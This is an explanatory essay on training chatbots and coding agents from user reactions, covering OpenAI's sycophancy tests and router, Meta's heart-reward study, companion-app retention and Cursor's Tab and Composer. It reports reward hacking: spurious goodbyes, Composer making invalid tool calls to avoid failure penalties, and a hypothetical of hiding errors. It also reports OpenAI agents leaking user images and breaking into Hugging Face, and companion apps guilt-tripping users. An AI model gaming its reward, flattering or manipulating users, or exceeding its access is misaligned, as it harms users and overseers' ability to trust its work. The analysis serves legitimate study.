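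The steps are almost the same as in GPT-5's training against flattery, but OpenAI used the labels to decide whether the model was fit for release and, as far as the card shows, did not train the model on them. A measure not used in training is more trustworthy because the model hasn't been trained to fit its quirks. The check is also useful for rare problems. OpenAI used it to estimate that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment rules, or about one violation in 2,100 answers. Few sets of hand-written test questions are large or varied enough to estimate a rate that low.

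The people whose conversations OpenAI reused never saw the new answers, so their approval had no effect on the result, unlike that of users in the A/B test of April 2025.

But this method rewrites only the last answer and leaves everything before it as the older model wrote it. If the new model would have drawn Joan into dependence over 40 messages, a test that starts at message 40 won't reveal it. OpenAI tests for some of this separately, with simulated users who hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The GPT-5 card had a separate section on sycophancy, but the baseline safety tests for GPT-5.4 don't have one.

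### The router learned from users' choices

GPT-5 also used the kind of signals that its sycophancy reward had avoided. At launch, ChatGPT ran GPT-5 as two main models, a fast one and a thinking one, with a router, a program that decided which model should answer each message. According to the card, OpenAI kept training the router on evidence from actual use, including users switching between models, "preference rates for responses", and a measure of whether answers were correct.

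Two of these three signals come from users. When someone gets a quick answer and switches to the thinking model by hand, the router probably chose wrongly. Preference rates presumably record which answers people liked better, though OpenAI doesn't define the term. So within one product, the router may have been rewarded for users' approval, or something close to it, while the models it chose between were rewarded for *not* flattering users.

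This is less worrying than training the chatbot itself on thumbs ratings, because the router only chooses which model answers. It can't learn to write the compliments Joan likes. It can only learn which model people who write like her prefer, and send her there. If that were the fast model, she would get one that scored 0.052 for sycophancy on OpenAI's own test, instead of 0.040. The two models may flatter in different conversations, so the router could do somewhat worse than that by picking the more flattering one each time, but every answer would still come from a model that OpenAI had trained against flattery.

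Users also have useful evidence about the choice of model, because they know whether an answer was good enough and whether they were willing to wait for a better one. Measured correctness provides some protection when users are wrong, at least for questions with a checkable answer, but it provides little for Joan's question.

In August 2025, OpenAI planned to merge the two models into one. A merged model could decide how long to think, and a company might want to train that decision on the same user signals. But the same model would also write the answer, so unless the company kept those signals from influencing the wording, a reward meant to teach the model when to think could also teach it to please users. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI intended this.

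### What content use costs in privacy

Training on what people type requires storing much more of their text than training a router on their clicks does. People may also have to read it. An outside human rater can't score an answer to Joan without seeing her question, and Tom's Guide has reported that OpenAI hired contractors for such reading (*OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*). Using contractors' ratings instead of Joan's own thumbs-up protects her from flattery, but it shows her finances to a stranger.

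The model itself may retain text it was trained on, which is called memorization. Training by imitation raises the probability of each token in a logged text, and if it goes far enough, the model can reproduce the text word for word. If the model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 82% of the time. The risk is greatest for text that occurs many times in the training data, which is one reason the best-known dispute is about journalism. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models have produced verbatim copies of its articles, as Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The risk is lower for a private chat, which normally occurs once, but the model might still memorize a phone number or an unusual name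 that a user repeats in every conversation.

Using Joan's conversation as a reinforcement learning task carries less of this risk than training the model to imitate it, because the model learns to produce its own high-scoring answers rather than to predict her question. It can still learn her details if a good answer repeats them.

Companies can reduce the risk by removing personal details before training. OpenAI removes account information, then filters out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. Such filters work best on details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, and are less useful when the story itself identifies someone, as it might if Joan's town has only one dental practice and one candle maker.

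Stored data can also leak without a model memorizing it. In its lawsuit, the Times obtained a court order in May 2025 requiring OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary ones. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, had put ChatGPT users' images on the internet.

### The image leak of September 2026

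On 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that agents in its research environment had posted images to image-hosting sites in 53 instances, using unlisted links. The images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. OpenAI said that this was "not an appropriate use of this data", and that it had got most of the images removed and was working on the rest.

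OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that the 53 cases could be 53 images or 53 users with several images each. It also says the people affected had "agreed" to let OpenAI train on their data, whereas Mills wrote that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is more accurate because the switch is on by default.

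The agents leaked stored image files rather than redrawing pictures a model had memorized. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, concluded that the agents had apparently got the images from OpenAI's training data. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, likewise says that the agents had access because OpenAI uses anonymized user data in part of its training.

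The reason the agents posted the images is not public. An agent working on a picture might upload it to an outside website because the site has a tool it needs. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's statement, reports that the agents sent out the data while using other companies' services. OpenAI found the leak during a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On its page about *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes that break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If the leak had a similar cause, then removing users' reactions from the reward protected users from one kind of reward hacking but not from another. An agent rewarded for finishing a task has no reason to flatter Joan,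 but it also has no reason to keep her photographs private unless the reward includes privacy.

Training on users' approval would not have kept the images safer, because a company has to store a conversation to learn from its thumbs-up rating. OpenAI's terms also allow the company to train on rated conversations even when the user has opted out. The main difference is that approval training would involve fewer conversations, since most are never rated.

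OpenAI says it can't trace the leaked images back to the accounts they came from. For most purposes, a privacy filter should prevent such tracing, but this also means OpenAI presumably can't notify the people whose images its agents posted.

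## Meta's experiment in training its assistant to earn heart reactions

In Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the company's assistant, Meta AI, that differed only in how strongly training rewarded hearts, and gave all three to real users. A user leaves a heart by pressing and holding an answer and picking the emoji. OpenAI never published a similar comparison of GPT-4o with and without its thumbs reward.

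### Why hearts

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta AI has enough traffic to collect many of them, and a heart is hard to misread. The team also wanted a signal connected with long-term satisfaction, so they checked which reactions on a new user's first day predicted that the user would still be active between the eighth and fourteenth days. They controlled for other differences, such as how many prompts the user sent on the first day.

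A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 31.6% do. The same rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds, so thumbs-down predicted leaving about as strongly as hearts predicted staying.

These are correlations. People who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back. If so, getting other users to give hearts wouldn't make them return. Meta has had trouble with substitute measures like this elsewhere. According to Social Media Today, its video recommendations matched users' interests only 48.3% of the time before it began surveying users directly, and more than 70% afterwards.

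### Predicting a heart

The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts. They took a million logged answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They included extra hearted answers, so these made up 10% of the examples instead of 0.1%. When given a random pair of answers, one with a heart and one without, from later conversations it had not seen, the reward model picked out the hearted one about 85% of the time.

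The zeros are a weak point, because a missing heart doesn't mean that the user disliked the answer. Few people, for example, think of sending a heart for a correct unit conversion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify this ambiguity as a general problem with data such as clicks and skips, and add that some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction.

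Users also give a heart to a single answer, while reward models usually learn from comparisons between two. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and removed one answer from each pair at random. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences. This suggests that rating single answers can work, but somebody had judged every answer in Anthropic's data, whereas most of Meta's users never judge any.

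The reward model gave high scores to warm, emotional language and to farewells, and its scores were a poor guide to whether an answer was true. The team expected the model to be useful only for tone and style.

The predicted heart rates matched users' behaviour well. The team averaged the predictions for each of ten earlier versions of the assistant over 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the averages with how the actual heart rate had changed when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still high. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to win hearts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions remain once a model is trained to raise them.

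Han and colleagues also suggest using the predictor to block the release of any version that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A less effusive version could fail the check on hearts even if its answers were better.

### Three versions of the assistant

All three versions started from Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model already trained to follow instructions. Besides the heart predictor, the team used a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both trained on comparisons by expert annotators. Each version wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This is close to repeated approval filtering, except that the filter used predicted hearts instead of real ones.

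The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. They therefore made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. Only the heart predictor scored answers to prompts in the heart set, so a charming reply received no penalty for being useless. The other two rewards could discourage such replies only indirectly, through what the assistant learned on other prompts.

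In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

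Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The larger gain is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, while the interval for the moderate version runs from under 1% to about 19%. Both calculations treat every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user may give dozens of hearts, so the real uncertainty is greater and the moderate gain could be due to chance.

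Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The comparison formula from earlier gives a more informative measure. By that formula, the 0.25-point gap between the aggressive version and the baseline means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52%. The drop in helpfulness was therefore modest, at least as the helpfulness reward model measured it.

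Safety also got slightly worse. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the heart predictor gave proper refusals low scores. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward instead. The rise in violations didn't grow with the weight on hearts, and without margins of error for these rates, it's hard to say how much of the rise is noise.

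### Why goodbyes paid

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answers stayed about the same length, but both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the reply that scored higher for hearts included the line "tough times are temporary", followed by a list of resources.

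The heart-trained versions also said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation, a user greeted the assistant, and it answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, the user typed gibberish, and the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

People often use a heart to close a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get one. Users were grateful for what came before the goodbye, but the reward model only had to predict hearts, and a goodbye was a useful clue. Follow-up questions had the opposite problem, because they keep the conversation going and any heart given at the end goes to a later message.

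The goodbyes can't account for much of the gain in hearts. About 28,000 of every million messages from the aggressive version contained "bye", up from 7,200. Even if each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, that would add only about 21 hearts per million messages, out of a gain of 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These kinds of conversation had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data. Someone talking about a break-up may want warmth, but people are also most likely to be lonely or upset in these conversations. The predictor received up to ten turns of a conversation, enough to pick up clues about who responds to warmth.

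### A predicted heart and a real one

Meta rewarded the assistant for predicted hearts, and the goodbyes show why that differs from rewarding it for real ones. The prediction for an answer $y$ to a conversation $x$ has two parts:

$$\hat a(x,y) = a(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

Here $a(x,y)$ is the chance that a real user would give the answer a heart, and $e(x,y)$ is the predictor's error. Training raises their sum, whether the increase comes from replies that users love or from the predictor's error. Answering "hello" with a goodbye, for example, raises only $e$, because the predictor scores it highly even though no user is likely to give it a heart.

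As in Anthropic's early work, these errors matter more as training goes on. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, describes how the reward usually keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then decline. Meta stopped training before real hearts began to decline. The average predicted score rose by about 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, somewhat more than real hearts did, though the differences are within the margin of error.

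A company can shrink $e$ by collecting hearts on the new version's answers and retraining the predictor on them. Users would ignore the misplaced goodbyes, so the predictor would learn to score them low. The company could also skip the predictor and reward the model for users' actual reactions to its latest output, as Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done with code that users accept.

Neither remedy addresses answers that real users like for bad reasons, because those answers count towards $a$. Fresh data makes the reward reflect users' weaknesses more accurately, as well as their needs. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, each round of training used feedback on the model's newest conversations, and harmful behaviour still emerged.

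It isn't very reassuring that the visible hack in Meta's experiment was silly rather than sinister, because anyone, including the user, can spot an unwanted goodbye. Flattery that works would look like success in Meta's results, since it satisfies the user and earns a real heart.

Han and colleagues did read responses from all three versions, and the changes they reported were cheerfulness and goodbyes, not bad advice or deceit. This is some evidence that a modest reward for hearts doesn't quickly make an assistant manipulative when other rewards counteract it. But reading a selection of responses would probably miss something that happens to 2% of users, and they concede that their method lacks the coverage to catch subtler changes.

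Meta's researchers also classed the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking, because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. That classification is generous, because the model said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions.

The study didn't measure manipulation, sycophancy, or any effect on users beyond their heart reactions. It also doesn't report whether people who got the heart-trained versions were more likely to stay, although that was a main reason for choosing hearts. The first-day figures suggest that any effect would have been tiny. The aggressive version raised the rate of heart reactions by 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to stay as strongly as the correlation implies, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

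### Whether contractors misrepresent users

Han and colleagues justify using hearts by arguing that contractors are the wrong judges. Contractors follow guidelines written by researchers, so a model trained on their ratings learns what researchers think users want. Real users have different goals and circumstances, and the more users there are, the less likely it is that a small paid group can represent them.

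This is a good argument on matters of taste. A contractor can't say whether Joan finds a joke funny or wants her advice in bullet points. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors also did leave InstructGPT hedging about cannonballs and pumpkins.

It's less convincing as an argument for hearts, which misrepresent users in their own way. Someone who gives fifty hearts a week influences the reward far more than someone who never gives any and so contributes only zeros. A person who liked the old follow-up questions but never thought to give them a heart had no way to keep them.

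Users who judge their own conversations also both write the prompts and rate the answers, an overlap that using contractors as raters avoids. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that having the same person do both leads to sycophancy. Schulman calls the choice between using the same person and using different people "important and understudied".

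The argument about contractors conflates whose preferences should count with whether people should judge answers to their own requests. Meta could have paid a representative sample of its users to rate answers to *other* people's requests. That would have addressed much of the objection to contractors without rewarding the assistant for swaying the person it's talking to. The ratings still wouldn't reflect what only Joan knows about her own situation.

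### What Meta did next

Meta was using some form of this method well before the study came out. It described an October 2023 conference talk as one that would explain how reinforcement learning with user feedback "plays a vital role in shaping our AI Agents" (Meta, 2023). One of the speakers, Han Fang, later co-wrote the hearts study. It's unclear what the earlier system rewarded, or whether Meta kept either heart-trained version in use after the test.

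By 2026 another Meta team had decided against rewarding predicted reactions directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built predictors of hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictors would be too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

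The team also found that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you and good night, and linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users rewarded the final answer rather than an earlier clarifying question, which trained the predictor to favor long answers over clarifying questions. The predictors also gave too much weight to how happy the user already seemed.

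The main reward for the characters therefore came from trained annotators. The team used the predictors of thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help rank the answers that the model would imitate.

Using annotators brought back some of the same problems, because Meta asked them which answer was more *engaging*, which is close to asking them to guess what users will enjoy. Meta also judged each new version by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased use, and the best result was a 19.4% rise in activity among people who used the characters at all.

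The exception was the twelfth version. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time, and activity among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned the reward model's errors, and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65%. The twelfth version shows that $e$ causes problems with annotators' judgments as well as with users' heart reactions. Meta noticed the problem because use fell, but use would have risen if the model had instead learned to make people depend on it.

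### Retention as a reward

Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as signals that later systems might reward. Lambert reported in 2025 that companies were under growing pressure to keep users, though people who trained models' behaviour told him retention wasn't "remotely on their radar".

Retention, like long-term satisfaction, is slow to measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Chai, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters. Measuring thirty-day retention takes thirty days, during which the same users have to keep the same chatbot. The researchers instead used quicker signs of interest, including whether the user kept writing after an answer. They trained a reward model on these signs and used it to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate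 answers, without retraining the chatbot itself. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

Meta's users tended to give heart reactions at the end of a conversation, so training for hearts rewarded goodbyes. Chai's method instead rewards continued conversation and counts the last answer before the user leaves as a failure, so a chatbot would do best by keeping the user from leaving.

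Some companion apps already behave like this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, including Chai, in which GPT-4o played the user. In 37% of cases the app tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or used a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, and people stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment.

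De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish how the apps came to use these tactics, which designers may have written in by hand. A reward for longer conversations would favour the tactics, but a reward for retention over a month might not, because they also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has used retention to choose system prompts, with more safeguards. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study Ash's conversations and propose changes to its system prompt. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and the company tried them on users for about two days at a time. In each round, it kept the prompt that brought the most people back the next day. After eight rounds, retention was about 13% higher, after correcting for the tendency to pick prompts that had done well by chance.

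The winning changes weren't obviously manipulative. One was called "Honest over agreeable", and the final prompt included an instruction for Ash to respect a user's request to drop a subject. But in the fourth round, a candidate meant to make Ash briefer raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8% while having an acceptable effect on retention. Only a separate check for sycophancy ruled it out.

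Zhu and colleagues defend the measure by citing a study in which people who used Ash more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This is another correlation, and they acknowledge that they would rather measure recovery if it didn't take so long. Under the current measure, a user who stops using Ash because they feel better and no longer need it counts as a loss, just like one who gave up on it.

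## Cursor's training of coding models on what programmers accept

A chatbot company seldom finds out how its advice turned out, but the maker of a code editor is better placed to, because the work the model helps with happens inside the editor. Cursor makes an editor of the same name with built-in AI models, and has trained two of them on programmers' live reactions. One, Tab, suggests the next edit as the programmer types. The other, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code to carry out a request such as "fix the login page".

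### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing.

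GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Parth Thakkar examined this filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

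Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold $\tau$, with a reward of $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection. Training pushes Tab to estimate the chance of acceptance, so Cursor doesn't have to supply it.

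The simple reward can favour short, easy suggestions over more useful ones. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept half the time earns 0.25, though the function saves far more typing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and the option of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

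C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Over the same work, programmers would therefore accept about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 790 suggestions and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions, which interrupt programmers, would fall by 30%, from 700 to about 487. That is an improvement, but it mostly shows that Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, not that it writes better code.

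Tab is rewarded when programmers accept its edits, which is a form of user approval. Acceptance is a clearer signal than Meta's hearts, because a programmer who ignores a suggestion and writes something else has in effect rejected it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method. This version counts pressing the Tab key as acceptance, and ten seconds without a press, or a different edit, as rejection, so it needs no separate reward model. Tab can do little to flatter a programmer in a few lines of code. It gets most of its reward by predicting what the programmer was about to write, though a hurried programmer may accept a plausible line without checking it.

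### A new version of Composer every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version, including on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version behind Auto, the setting that picks a model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. Tab's cycle takes between one and a half and two hours.

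The speed keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so. Reinforcement learning estimates which small change to the model's current behaviour would raise the reward, and the basic estimate is valid only for answers the current model wrote. Suppose users find Composer's explanations too short, and an update makes them longer. If Cursor trained on the old log again, longer explanations would still look better than short ones, and the model would keep lengthening them past the length users wanted. Answers from the updated model would show that the gain was shrinking. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overshooting as a reason to avoid old data. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch, so a company with few users would struggle to copy the method.

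Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and they are hard to judge because Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to last to count as surviving. If the change is relative and 80% of edits survived before, about 82% would survive now. The fall in latency could mean that Composer wasted fewer steps or did less work. Cursor also doesn't say whether the reward used the same measures as the test. If it did, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025.

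### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Fresh data can't correct a reward that counts the wrong thing, and Cursor found two such faults.

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

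Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Composer could learn to make invalid calls without planning to, because each failure made a proper attempt at that kind of task less likely. Since probabilities add up to one, invalid calls became more likely even though Cursor never rewarded them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scores −1, a proper attempt has the higher average score again.

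Tab also gets a reward of zero when it shows nothing. Cursor intended this for Tab, because a programmer who hasn't asked for anything loses little if it suggests nothing. But a programmer who has asked Composer to fix the login page wants it to try, or at least to be told honestly that it can't.

The other fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however often Composer did it. Without a change, the share of responses containing edits would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula or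 explain how they discovered the invalid tool calls.

Meta's reward for hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions. We can't tell from either result how many questions users wanted, because both came from how each company calculated its reward.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because the model can exploit a flaw at any step between the user's reaction and the reward. But they argue that hacking is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users are trying to get something done and will react when it doesn't work, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw in the training system.

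Cursor's two examples only partly support this. Users who got an invalid tool call instead of a fix were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance didn't affect the reward. Whatever users thought of the extra questions, their reactions didn't lower the reward enough to discourage Composer from asking them. Cursor's engineers caught that problem by watching how often Composer edited code, which they could also have done in a simulation.

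Cursor later caught hacks in simulated training. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests determining the reward. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out the form of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both. Live training avoids this particular kind of cheating because a real request has no deleted answer to recover.

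The claim is most convincing when failures show up quickly. If an edit breaks the program, the programmer usually finds out the next time it runs, and Composer gets its feedback within an hour of most edits. The claim is much less convincing when the user can't judge the work. Suppose a shop's payment program sometimes crashes, and Composer hides the error instead of fixing the cause. The crashes stop, so the programmer keeps the edit. At the end of the month the accounts don't add up, but by then Cursor may have counted the edit as a success and released more than a hundred newer versions.

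Suppose hiding the error gets a reward of 1 if the programmer doesn't notice in time and $-1$ if they do, while an honest reply that Composer hasn't found the cause gets 0. If a share $d$ of programmers notice, hiding the error gets $1-2d$ on average, which is more than the honest reply gets if fewer than half of them notice. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to do something similar.

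People who can't program are even worse judges of code. If Joan asks Composer for a web page that takes orders for her candles, she can check that orders arrive, but not whether the page exposes her customers' addresses to anyone who guesses the right link. She will happily keep the code, but her approval is no evidence of whether it is secure.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it gives a better model by definition. This is true, but the hard part is finding such a reward. Even a perfect measure of Joan's satisfaction today would miss the exposed addresses.

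### Code that stays in use and a user who is pleased

Cursor's measures differ from a thumbs-up because they concern outcomes rather than expressions of pleasure. A programmer who types "perfect, thanks" before running the code is expressing pleasure. An example of an outcome is that the code is still in the program a month later and passes its tests. In the earlier notation, approval $a(u',x,y)$ depends on $u'$, the user's state of mind after reading the answer, while an outcome reward would be $o(w')$, where $w'$ is the state of the program some time after the edit. A confident summary can change $u'$ without making a failing test pass.

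In practice the two overlap. A person decides whether to keep an edit, so $u'$ still affects whether it persists. The programmer may keep it because it works, because Composer's explanation was convincing, or because nobody looked at that file again. Programmers also delete good code when plans change. Still, an edit has to pass the compiler, the tests and perhaps a colleague's review, and charm doesn't help with any of these.

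Rewarding a model for avoiding dissatisfied follow-ups is closer to an ordinary approval reward. The model can avoid them by writing better code or by describing mediocre code more reassuringly. Pressing Tab is also a quick judgment, made before the code has run. GitHub moved towards measuring outcomes when it began to optimise Copilot for accepted and *retained* characters, which excludes text that the programmer accepts and then deletes. GitHub reports a 20% increase on that measure.

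Outcomes are unusually easy to observe in coding because the program stays in the editor. A company that applied Cursor's method to personal advice would mostly see users' reactions, such as Joan's gratitude.

Cursor expects coding to change too, with agents taking on work that lasts hours. Users would respond less often, but they would be judging finished work, which Jackson and colleagues think will give a clearer signal. This would move the reward towards outcomes in one respect. But a user who comes back to 3,000 changed lines can't read them all before reacting, and may mostly be judging the model's own summary of what it did.

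### Why companies want live reactions

Users' reactions are free, whereas hiring contractors to judge code is unusually expensive, because contractors who can judge a change to a large program have to be programmers and would expect a programmer's pay. Cursor's researchers describe a 10- to 100-fold increase in use and ask how to get a training signal from trillions of tokens.

They also have a technical reason to train on real users. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A second language model can play the user, but it introduces errors that training on real users avoids. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast with Cursor's Federico Cassano, Cursor planned to get a useful version of Composer to users quickly and then specialise it around how they used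 it.

This is a strong argument for learning from users, and learning from them favors companies that already have many. But it doesn't show that users' reactions have to be the reward. Cursor could use dissatisfaction only to find failures, as OpenAI could with a thumbs-down, and leave the scoring to tests or expert programmers, though this would make the training somewhat less realistic.

Part of the burden falls on users, who work with each new version before anyone knows how it behaves in practice. Cursor tests each version before releasing it because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways.

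Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Such a version could learn a company's house style, but also which faults the company tends to miss. Hidden faults would stay in the code more often at a firm that rarely reviews it than at one that checks every line, so the reward would favour different behaviour for different customers, as with gameable users.

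### Cursor's later models

Cursor's publications on its next models describe much less reliance on users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), also from March, describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions, and none of the rewards it describes comes from live users. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice. It also added rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training the team watched for odd behaviour, such as long passages of reasoning left in code comments, and added more rewards when needed.

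Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. It also used a method to correct a single mistake in a long piece of work. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to match the changed probabilities without the hint. This discourages bad tool calls without waiting for users to react badly to them.

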